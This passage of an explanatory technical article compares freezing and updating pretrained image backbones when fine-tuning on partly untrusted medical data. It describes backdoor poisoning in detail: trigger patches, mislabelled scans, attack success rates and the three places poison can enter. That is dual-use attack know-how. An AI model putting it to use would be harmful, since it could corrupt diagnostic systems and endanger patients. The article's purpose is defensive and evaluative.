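# Fine-tuning trusted pretrained models on partly untrusted data in specialised fields: when to freeze the model and when to update it

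## What is trusted, what is not, and how triggers are measured

To build a specialised image-recognition system, a hospital, laboratory or mapping agency usually takes a model that someone else has trained on a very large, general collection of images and trains it further on a much smaller collection of its own. Engineers call the first stage pretraining and the second adaptation, or fine-tuning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) wrote in *BadNets* that training a network from scratch takes weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one often takes only a few hours on a single processor.

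Fine-tuning a pretrained model makes the user dependent on whoever made the model and, in many cases, whoever supplied the new data. An attacker who compromises either source can plant a hidden fault in the finished system. The share of the model that the user retrains affects both the system's accuracy and its exposure to such faults.

A hypothetical hospital wants software to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal". It has 4,000 labelled scans of its own, and eight outside clinics send it another 6,000. It downloads a well-known public image model and fine-tunes it on all 10,000 scans. The hospital knows how its own radiologists work, but not who labelled the clinics' scans or who handled the files on the way.

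### The backbone, the head and four ways to adapt them

The pretrained part of the model is its backbone. It turns each image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, which might record edges, textures or shapes. The head is a small component that turns these features into an answer for the new task. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the backbone (which they call the "encoder") as g and the head as f, so the whole model computes f(g(x)) for an input x. The simplest head is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. If the hospital's backbone produces 768 features, a linear head for two classes has only 1,538 adjustable numbers.

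Linear probing trains just those numbers and keeps the backbone frozen, so a given scan produces exactly the same features after adaptation as before. This is also true with a bigger head, such as the three-layer one that Zhang and colleagues train in some of their experiments.

Partial fine-tuning updates some layers of the backbone, usually the last ones, and freezes the rest. For example, *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) unfreezes only the final block. It trains that block at a learning rate of 0.00005, a twentieth of the rate for the new components on top, so that the pretrained weights change slowly.

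Much of a network consists of large tables of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each chosen table W fixed and adds a correction to it, so the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables that the user trains. A 768 by 768 table holds 589,824 weights. At rank four, B is 768 by 4 and A is 4 by 768, which makes 6,144 trainable numbers. The features still change although W is fixed, because the correction takes part in every calculation.

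Full fine-tuning updates all or nearly all of the model's parameters, while LoRA can train far fewer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on CT scans in which rank-four LoRA trained 68,100 parameters and full fine-tuning trained 62.1 million.

All four methods are in use. Of the 705 medical-imaging studies in that review, 219 used LoRA or another method that trains few parameters, 118 used full fine-tuning, 35 used partial fine-tuning, and 61 trained a component on top of a frozen backbone. Another 251 mixed approaches or applied them in sequence. The count for frozen backbones understates how common they are in practice, because Phuntsho and colleagues did not include a study just because it fitted a head to fixed features.

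The important difference between these training methods for security is which parts of the model the new data can influence. Under linear probing, a bad scan can influence only the head. Partial fine-tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning also let it influence the features.

### A backdoor in its simplest form

Suppose someone at one of the clinics takes 100 scans that show pneumonia, adds a small white square to the corner of each, and changes their labels to "normal". The hospital trains the model on them along with the rest of the data. Nothing in the lungs explains the "normal" labels on these scans, but the white square always comes with that label, so the model learns to link the two. Anyone who can get a white square into the corner of a scan can then make the software overlook pneumonia.

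The square is the trigger, and the learned link between the square and "normal" is the backdoor. The 100 altered scans are poisoned samples. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, a study of attacks on medical models, express the victim's training as a single minimisation, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(F_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L(F_\theta(T(x)),\,t)$$

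L is the penalty for a wrong answer, D_c holds the clean samples and D_p the poisoned ones, T adds the trigger, and t is the attacker's chosen answer. θ is the part of the model the user trains, which is the head alone in linear probing and the entire model in full fine-tuning. The hospital minimises the whole sum without knowing that it has two parts. If the model has enough capacity to fit both, minimising the sum does not require giving up accuracy on ordinary scans.

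Gu and colleagues demonstrated this recipe in 2017 on handwritten digits, with a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the corner. They tried all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and they gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered digits. Gu and colleagues also tested photographs of US traffic signs. When a yellow square the size of a sticky note was added as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean network.

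In those experiments the attacker ran the training, which is more power than a dishonest clinic would have. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes later work in which the attacker only contributed data and needed far fewer poisoned samples. Some attacks replace the visible patch with a trigger too faint to notice. "Clean-label" attacks leave every label correct, but they usually need more poisoned samples.

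### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two measurements describe a model that may have a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that receive the attacker's chosen answer. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with F(x) for the model's final answer and P for the distribution of clean inputs x with true labels y,

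$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[F(x)=y]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[F(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t]$$

The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. Classifying a normal scan as normal is not evidence of an attack, even if the scan contains a white square.

An attacker wants both numbers to be high. The invented results below show why the hospital could miss the problem. The hospital tests three versions of its model on 1,000 scans (600 normal and 400 with pneumonia). Afterwards, someone adds the white square to the 400 pneumonia scans and runs them again.

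| Training data | Normal scans correct (of 600) | Pneumonia scans correct (of 400) | Clean accuracy | Pneumonia scans with the square called "normal" (of 400) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 558 | 352 | 91.0% | 50 | 12.5% |
| With a backdoor | 560 | 348 | 90.8% | 388 | 97.0% |
| With many random label errors | 528 | 320 | 84.8% | 82 | 20.5% |

The backdoored model gets two fewer scans right than the clean one. On a test of this size, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 0.9 points, so clean accuracy can't distinguish the two. A hospital that accepts any model above 90% accuracy would accept both and reject the model with random label errors, even though that model has no backdoor.

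Even the clean model has a nonzero attack success rate, because it misses some pneumonia anyway and the patch can cover useful parts of the image. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect with traffic signs, where the yellow square alone cut a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with an unpoisoned model's rate on the same triggered inputs.

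Real measurements closely follow the invented pattern. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits and poisoned the data in two ways. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that in this study worked directly on the pixels, had an accuracy of 90.05% on clean data. Accuracy fell to 83.00% when they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels. When they instead added a white three-by-three-pixel square to 20% of the images and relabelled them all as zero, clean accuracy was 89.80% and the attack success rate was 98.84%. Even with only 5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 98.56% of triggered images, with no loss of clean accuracy.

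### Untargeted poisoning and honest mistakes

Random label changes of this kind are untargeted poisoning, where the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these availability attacks and says that ordinary performance figures usually reveal them because the damage is broad. This is mostly right, but it depends on the model. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy on the digits when a fifth of its labels were wrong. Poisoning can also be targeted without using a trigger, when the attacker wants the model to misjudge one particular input, such as a single patient's scan.

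Label noise can be accidental, as when a radiologist misses a faint shadow or a clerk swaps two files. Such mistakes reduce accuracy, but they rarely pair the same visual pattern with the same wrong label, as a backdoor requires.

A model can learn a trigger that nobody planted. If a clinic that mostly screens healthy people has a scanner that prints a mark in the corner of each image, the model may come to associate the mark with "normal". NIST cites a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Sabotage and coincidence can therefore differ only in someone's intent, which is not recorded in the training data.

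### Three places for the poison

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three threats to someone who adapts a pretrained model:

- Encoder poisoning: the attacker supplies a backbone that already contains a backdoor, and the user's own data may be perfectly clean.
- Dataset poisoning: the backbone is clean, and the attacker gets a limited number of triggered samples into the fine-tuning data.
- Adaptive poisoning: the attacker compromises both, with the same trigger. This could happen if the hospital bought its model and its data from one dishonest supplier, and cleaning up only one of the two might then leave the backdoor working.

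A hospital with a trustworthy backbone and scans of uncertain quality is exposed to dataset poisoning. If its finished model responds to a trigger, the model learned it from the scans, so it is called a learned trigger. If the hospital was wrong to trust the backbone, it is exposed to encoder poisoning. The trigger is then inherited, and freezing the backbone preserves it along with everything else the backbone contains. Both kinds of poisoning can occur together, since unrelated attackers may each have reached a different part of the system.

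Freezing a clean backbone does not fully protect against dataset poisoning. In one test by Zhang and colleagues that trained only the head, an attack using a patch still succeeded 92% of the time. They also assume that an attacker who poisons the dataset knows nothing about the backbone, which seems too optimistic for a hospital that uses a well-known public model. Goldblum and colleagues point out that most adaptation starts from a few standard models, so an attacker can prepare poison for all of them.

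It is harder to say how likely these attacks are in practice. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from data the public sent them. A hospital that retrains once, on scans from eight known clinics, is less exposed.

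### What trust can rest on

Zhang and colleagues list three ways in which a backbone gets poisoned, and each calls for a different check. The provider may be dishonest, so it matters who made the model. A third party may have added a backdoor to a sound model and uploaded it to a public repository, so the hospital should check that its file is identical to the provider's release, for instance by comparing cryptographic checksums. Or someone may have poisoned the pretraining data of an honest provider. Only an audit of the training data would help in that case, because the poisoned model would still come from a reputable provider and match its checksum.

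The first two checks take little effort. The audit is usually impractical, because public backbones are often trained on millions of images that nobody has inspected individually. "Trusted" therefore tends to mean a known maker and a verified file, plus some confidence in how the maker collected its data. Even if the hospital also tests the model, trusting it is still a judgement about probabilities.

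Fine-tuning data are partially untrusted when the user can vouch for some contributors or labels but not others, and does not know how much of the rest is poisoned, if any. Medical data are often like this. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) note that health care training data can come from hundreds of collection points, and that technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators can all add to them in their normal work. Existing quality checks look for mislabelling and technical failures, and a carefully made poisoned scan can pass them. In one of the paper's scenarios, all of which are hypothetical, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 samples each. If 250 of one institution's samples are poisoned, they make up 1.25% of its contribution and 0.025% of the whole dataset.

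Percentages of poison need careful reading for this reason, and because researchers calculate them from different totals. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poison 20% of the target class in a dataset with ten equal classes, which is only about 2% of all the images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found that the same percentage of poison can succeed at very different rates depending on the size of the dataset, and concluded that it is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Abtahi and colleagues go further and argue that the absolute number matters, and that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are often enough regardless of the dataset's size. Their range comes from laboratory experiments, many of them on standard benchmarks with no medical images, so the invented hospital cannot use it to set a safe threshold. But 100 poisoned scans would be easy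 to overlook among the 6,000 it gets from outside.

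## Why freezing the backbone can cost or save accuracy

Freezing the backbone protects the features from bad scans but also keeps good scans from improving them. Whether this lowers the finished model's accuracy depends mostly on how well the pretrained features already suit the task and how many labelled examples the user has.

### Two sources of error

Suppose for now that all the hospital's scans are honest and correctly labelled. A linear head on a frozen backbone can still go wrong for two reasons. The features may lack something the task needs, or hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Some error would then remain even with unlimited scans. Alternatively, the features may be good enough, but the hospital has too few scans to find the best weights. If R(n) is the expected error after training on n labelled scans, then

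$$R(n) = R(\infty) + [R(n) - R(\infty)]$$

R(∞) is the floor, the error that no amount of labelled data removes. The part in brackets is the small-sample error, which shrinks as n grows. Freezing the backbone tends to raise the floor, because training can then choose only among heads, while full fine-tuning can also choose among features. But full fine-tuning usually has a larger small-sample error, because it adjusts far more parameters than a small dataset can determine.

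*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) uses a finer version of this split to compare 169 frozen pretrained image backbones. In the recent ones, the largest part of the error came from training the linear head on limited data. The split also explains why the better of two backbones can depend on the number of labels. With every available label, one backbone reached 76% accuracy and another reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, the first reached only 37% and the second 63%.

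The choice between freezing and updating can switch in the same way. Suppose the hospital's error, in percent, is 10 + 2,000/n with linear probing and 6 + 10,000/n with full fine-tuning. (These formulas are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Labelled scans | Error with linear probing | Error with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2,000 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
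| 4,000 | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 10.2% | 7.0% |

The hospital should freeze the backbone if it has fewer than 2,000 scans and update it if it has more. If a better backbone lowered the error floor for linear probing from 10% to 7%, the threshold would rise to 8,000 scans.

The table also shows that adding the 6,000 outside scans to the hospital's own 4,000 cuts the error by 1.5 points with full fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 points with linear probing. A hospital that freezes the backbone may therefore lose little accuracy by leaving out the outside scans, unless they come from types of patients or scanners that its own collection lacks.

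In practice, full fine-tuning can overtake freezing much earlier. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

All of this assumes that the model will see the same kind of images in use as in training. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the idea of feature distortion, studied what happens when it doesn't. They found that full fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, so that the model does better on familiar data but worse on data from a different source (shifted data).

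Their theory uses a model with two linear layers:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

B is the backbone, a table of numbers that turns the input x into a shorter list of features, and v is the head. The correct answers come from an ideal backbone and head of the same form, and the pretrained B is close to the ideal backbone. The training inputs do not vary in every possible direction. For example, if all the hospital's scans came from one machine, they would contain none of the variation that a different machine would introduce.

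During full fine-tuning, one step of training with learning rate η changes the backbone by

$$\Delta B = -2\eta \sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^\top, \qquad r_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i$$

where r_i is the model's current error on training example i. Now take a direction u that is perpendicular to every training input. Since each x_iᵀu is zero, ΔB u is also zero, and the features in that direction stay exactly as they were. Only the features in directions that the training data cover can change.

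A small example, adapted from a diagram in the paper, shows why this causes trouble. Each input has two numbers, and the backbone adds them to make a single feature, x₁ + x₂. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the feature is perfect and the ideal head multiplies it by 2. But x₂ is zero in all the training data, so a typical training input is (1, 0), with the answer 2.

Linear probing finds the multiplier 2, which is also right for the unfamiliar input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say at zero, and adjusts the head and the backbone's weight on x₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, the difference between the squares of these two numbers stays constant, so the head ends at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The backbone's weight on x₂ is still 1. The model gives the right answer for (1, 0), but it gives 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1), because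 the head has adjusted to features that changed only for inputs like the training data.

Stopping training early would not help here, because the head rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts from random values or zero, full fine-tuning has some error on shifted data throughout training. As the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. On familiar data, full fine-tuning does better if the features are even slightly wrong, because it can correct them to fit the training data and linear probing can't.

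The experiments with deep networks agreed on average. The right-hand column of the table shows a remedy that trains the head first and then the whole model.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first, then whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (6 datasets) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted (10 datasets) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. It led by 18 to 24 points on three of them, which account for most of the average difference, and by 2 to 6 points on the other five. Full fine-tuning won on the two datasets whose creators tried to copy the original data closely. It also won on shifted animal photographs, by 71% to 66%, when the researchers used a weaker backbone. Both exceptions fit the theory, which requires good features and a large shift.

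Kumar and colleagues also measured how far full fine-tuning moved the features on the animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small, so the linear model is only a rough guide to deep networks.

### Training the head first

The remedy is to train the head on the frozen backbone until it stops improving, and only then update the whole model. In the tiny example, the head reaches 2 during the first stage, which leaves no error on the training data, so the second stage doesn't change the features. Real features are imperfect and still change a little, but on the animal photographs they changed 17 to 19 times less than under ordinary full fine-tuning. Training the head first adds little computation.

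The proof for this remedy covers only the case of perfect features, where linear probing alone would be enough. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to Transformers and to LoRA. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) shows, in a linear model, that training the head first also helps when sites differ in how inputs relate to labels, as when two clinics label similar scans differently.

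In the linear model of *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the longer the head trains alone, the less the features change when the whole model is then fine-tuned. This helps preserve the pretrained features, but if they hardly change, classes that overlapped in them will still overlap.

A more serious limit appears when the task needs a feature that the backbone lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a small network that has all but one of the features it needs. Training the head alone first gives the existing features the wrong weights, because they compensate for the missing one. When the whole network is then trained and the new feature emerges, the head has to readjust, and the old features are distorted anyway. In a simulation with 20 known features and one missing, head-first training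 did well for a while and then got worse, and by the end it had distorted the features about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning.

Two other methods did better in that simulation. One gives the backbone a much lower learning rate than the head, and the other penalises moving the backbone's weights away from their pretrained values. Both learned the new feature and kept the old ones, although they took longer. The retinal-imaging study used a mild form of the first method when it trained its last backbone block at a twentieth of the head's learning rate. But head-first training had beaten both methods on Kumar and colleagues' animal photographs. The simulation used artificial data and a two-layer network, so it doesn't settle which method a hospital should prefer.

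Recent results on larger networks are also mixed. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. Nearly all the damage could depend on which backbone was used. One model got worse in 19 of 24 conditions, while another improved in 19 of 25. The study attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it did not test training the head first. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that, even with the head trained first, updating the full model often hurt performance when labelled data were scarce.

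Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest counter-evidence in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They trained a model on one style of image, such as sketches, and tested it on other styles, using seven methods that included linear probing and full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles closely tracked accuracy on the familiar one, so they found no trade-off between the two. Kumar and colleagues had used the same collection of images, and linear probing was ahead there on both familiar and shifted styles. The trade-off in their averages came from other datasets. A shift in the data therefore does not by itself make freezing the better choice.

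### When frozen features should be enough

Freezing should reduce accuracy only slightly if the classes are nearly linearly separable in the features, meaning that weighted sums of the features can classify most examples correctly. This is more likely if the backbone saw similar inputs in pretraining. With such features, the case for freezing is stronger when labels are scarce, because the small-sample error of full fine-tuning is largest then. It is also stronger when the data the model will meet in use differs from the training data, because feature distortion lowers accuracy on such data.

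Whether freezing helps accuracy depends on more than how similar the inputs look. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse simple networks in which each task depends on a limited set of features. They found that the best balance between reusing old features and learning new ones depended on how many features the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks shared and on how much data there was. Similarly, in controlled comparisons on medical imaging, Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking of freezing, partial updating and full updating.

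Freezing is more likely to reduce accuracy when the images come from a type of sensor that is new to the backbone. Most public backbones learned from ordinary colour photographs, and a radar image or an ultrasound scan can differ from these in almost every respect. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, an earlier version of the same review, that medical images are often grey, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional. A widely used model for outlining objects in photographs did poorly on the pancreas and the spine until researchers adapted it.

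A frozen backbone can also lose fine spatial detail. If it condenses a whole image into 768 numbers, it may drop a hairline fracture unlike anything in its pretraining data, and updating the backbone can teach it to keep such detail. But updating can't recover detail that was lost before the image reached the model. If the hospital shrinks a scan from 3,000 pixels across to 224, each remaining pixel covers a patch about 13 pixels wide, and the fracture may be gone whether the backbone is frozen or updated.

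Dense outputs, which give an answer for every pixel, need both detail and exact position. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) studied the outlining of organs in 3D scans, using a frozen backbone whose features barely change from one scanner to another. They proved that such features alone limit performance if the raw image holds further information about the answer. They kept the backbone frozen and also gave the raw image to the trainable part of the model. When they simply added the image, the model relied on it and ignored the stable features, so they randomly blanked out some of the inputs during training. A user can therefore sometimes keep a trusted backbone unchanged and still supply the detail its features lack.

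Frozen features can also carry unwanted information, such as which medical centre an image came from. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) found that one backbone's features grouped tissue images by medical centre rather than by whether they showed cancer. After they updated the backbone to ignore differences between centres, its features grouped the images by cancer instead. All ten backbones they treated became less sensitive to the source of the image. Most of the researchers work for a company and were testing its method. The method was also designed to reduce this sensitivity, so ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled scans might not have the same effect.

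### Using learning curves to find the cause

The hospital can find out which kind of error it has by training several models on growing amounts of data and seeing where each one's error levels off. It should use only data it has verified, since mislabelled or poisoned samples could affect the models differently and spoil the comparison.

It might set aside 1,000 of its own 4,000 scans for testing, with no patient in both the test and training sets. It then trains on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of the rest, repeating each size with several random selections. At each size it trains a linear probe, a nonlinear head on the same frozen backbone, and a partially fine-tuned model with the last block of the backbone unfrozen. It needs to tune settings such as the learning rate equally carefully for all three, or the comparison will favour whichever was tuned most carefully.

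| What the curves show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All three level off at about the same accuracy | The features are good enough, and the remaining errors come from noisy labels, image quality or a limit that all three share | Freeze, with a linear head |
| The nonlinear head levels off well above the linear probe, and partial fine-tuning adds nothing | The features hold the information, but not in a form a weighted sum can use | Freeze, with a nonlinear head |
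| Both frozen models level off, and partial fine-tuning pulls further ahead as data grow | The features lack something the task needs | Update some of the backbone |
| The linear probe leads, and all three are still climbing | There are too few labels to support more flexible models | Freeze for now and collect more verified labels |
| Partial fine-tuning leads on the hospital's own scans but trails on another site's | Updating has distorted the features, or tied them to local quirks | Freeze, or try head-first training or a slower backbone |

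Dubois and colleagues use a probe's error on its own training data to estimate the floor, and the gap between training and test error to estimate the small-sample error. If the hospital's linear probe gets 90% of its training scans and 89% of its test scans right, more scans will hardly help it. This method only works with plenty of data, because a linear head with 768 features can usually fit 500 scans perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its training error at that size can't be used to estimate the floor.

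A linear probe can do poorly even when the backbone is adequate, because most probes use only the last layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained probes on every layer of an image model. The last layer worked well on data similar to the pretraining images, but earlier layers became more useful as the data became less similar. The hospital should probe a few earlier layers before it decides to unfreeze anything. If it already has a finished model that performs badly, it can also train a new head on that model's frozen features. If the new head performs well, the features already contained the necessary information and the problem was the old head, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) points out.

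When the backbone needs to change, a small change may be enough. Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, compared methods on a small collection of texture photographs with six backbones. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on all six, by 2 to 6 points, so the frozen features were missing something. But LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of the six. For one backbone, it trained about 741,000 parameters instead of 87.6 million. This suggests that the features needed a modest correction, and that adjusting every parameter wasted some of the limited data.

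Curves from a single site can still be misleading. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen backbones on images of white blood cells. All of them scored almost perfectly on the dataset that supplied the training images, and all lost at least a third of their score on average when the images came from elsewhere. The backbone that ranked first on the original dataset ranked tenth on the most different one. This comparison covered only frozen backbones, but a separate fine-tuning experiment in the study found that exposure to a scanner's images can selectively improve results on images from the same source. Whether it freezes or updates the backbone, the hospital needs test scans from the places where it will use the model. Its own radiologists could check and relabel a few hundred scans from each clinic and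 keep them out of training.

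## Measured accuracy of frozen and updated models in specialised fields

Medical imaging researchers have compared different ways of adapting the same pretrained model, and no single way has consistently performed best. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 473 included some kind of controlled comparison between versions that started from the same pretrained model.

Only 173 of the 705 studies had confirmed external validation, which means testing on data from a site or population that supplied no training data. Of the 473 studies with a controlled comparison, 138 tested at least one of the compared versions this way. The reviewers rated no study as strong evidence and had at least some concern about bias in every one. Most published accuracy gaps between frozen and updated models were therefore measured on data similar to the training data, where feature distortion does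 the least harm.

Many of these studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 (50%), and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Tests on familiar data

Full fine-tuning usually does better than linear probing when the training and test images come from the same collection and there are thousands of labels. In *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*, Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2023) adapted eight pretrained backbones to four medical datasets. With a linear head, updating the backbone instead of freezing it improved results for all eight on every dataset. The table gives the results for DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million general photographs and was the most consistent of the newer backbones.

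| Dataset | Images | Measure | Frozen, linear head | Frozen, large head | Full fine-tuning, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 3,662 | Kappa | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | AUROC | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Skin lesions | about 25,300 | Recall | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | AUROC | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.812 |

Kappa measures agreement with the experts' grades. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large mistakes lower the score more than small ones. Recall is the share of cases of each type that the model finds.

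A linear probe can overstate the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone, as the column for the large head shows. Replacing the linear head with a much larger one closed roughly two thirds to five sixths of the gap with the backbone still frozen. So the frozen features held much of the needed information, but in a form that a weighted sum could not use. The large head also received features for every patch of the image, while the linear head received a single summary of the whole image. When the researchers updated the backbone as well, the large head never beat the linear one.

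This "head" was a second neural network with about 87 million parameters, as many as the backbone. A hospital that used such a head would freeze the backbone but still train as many parameters on its new data as in full fine-tuning.

The gap between frozen and updated models persists with better general-purpose backbones. *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models* (2025) tested a range of backbones, including several newer ones, on the same four medical collections. Updating the backbones still brought substantial gains, with both simple and more complex heads.

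The backbone that performs best when frozen may not perform best after updating. Zoellin, Merk and György (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, tested 34 backbones on 39 eye-imaging tasks from 21 public datasets. They found that a backbone's rank in low-compute tests on frozen features did not reliably predict its rank after full fine-tuning. A hospital that intends to update its backbone therefore shouldn't choose one by linear probing alone.

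### Fewer labels

The advantage of updating can be small even on familiar data, and it tends to shrink as labels become scarce. In *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024) pretrained a backbone on 11,467 lesions from 3D CT scans, then adapted it to identify which of eight parts of the body a lesion came from. They tested it on 1,221 lesions.

With all the labels, full fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy of 0.804 (95% confidence interval 0.775 to 0.835), against 0.779 (0.750 to 0.810) for a linear classifier on frozen features. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so common classes don't dominate. The intervals overlap a good deal, so the true difference could be close to zero.

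Pai and colleagues then cut the training data to a half, a fifth and a tenth. At every size, the frozen version significantly outperformed the rival models, which included other pretrained backbones and a network trained from scratch. The fully updated version lost its significant lead once only a fifth of the labels remained. Its performance also dropped sharply on a second task, judging whether lung nodules were malignant, when the training set shrank from 507 nodules to about 100. This is the crossing of learning curves we would expect from splitting error into an error floor and small-sample error.

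Comparing two versions of one backbone can't show whether the backbone is worth using. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Renal Lesion Stratification in CT* (2026) tested several medical backbones, including the one from Pai and colleagues, on kidney lesions. The frozen backbones reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.77, while a conventional method that measures texture and shape with fixed formulas reached 0.88. After fine-tuning, Pai and colleagues' backbone did not perform significantly differently from a network trained from scratch. The hospital should check that a backbone beats a simple alternative before comparing ways to adapt it.

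### How the backbone learned its features

Two backbones pretrained on the same images can differ greatly in how much they need updating. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* shows this on photographs that cover most of the retina. The task was to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale, with 6,247 training images. The researchers trained a head on each frozen backbone, then repeated the experiment with the backbone's last block unfrozen.

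| Backbone | How it was pretrained | Frozen (kappa) | Last block updated (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, retinal | Filling in hidden parts of about 100,000 retinal images | 0.325 | 0.544 |
| MAE, general | Filling in hidden parts of general photographs | 0.533 | 0.820 |
| Supervised | Naming the objects in the same photographs | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| DINOv1 | Matching different views of the same photographs | 0.860 | 0.884 |
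| DINOv3 | Matching views, with far more photographs | 0.863 | 0.895 |

Updating one block improved all five backbones, by more than 0.2 for the two pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images and by 0.02 to 0.03 for the other three. Filling in hidden parts trains a backbone to encode what it needs to reconstruct an image, and those features don't necessarily separate diseased eyes from healthy ones.

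The choice of backbone affected accuracy more here than the choice between freezing and updating. Even after the update, the general MAE backbone scored lower than the frozen supervised and DINO backbones. Pretraining on retinal images didn't guarantee good features, although the retinal backbone was also smaller and was pretrained on fewer images.

With less data, updating can do real harm. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) used only 516 retinal photographs to train and test models that separate diseased from normal eyes. Ten-fold cross-validation left about 464 images for training each model and about 52 for testing it. One backbone, RETFound, had learned from retinal images by the same fill-in method.

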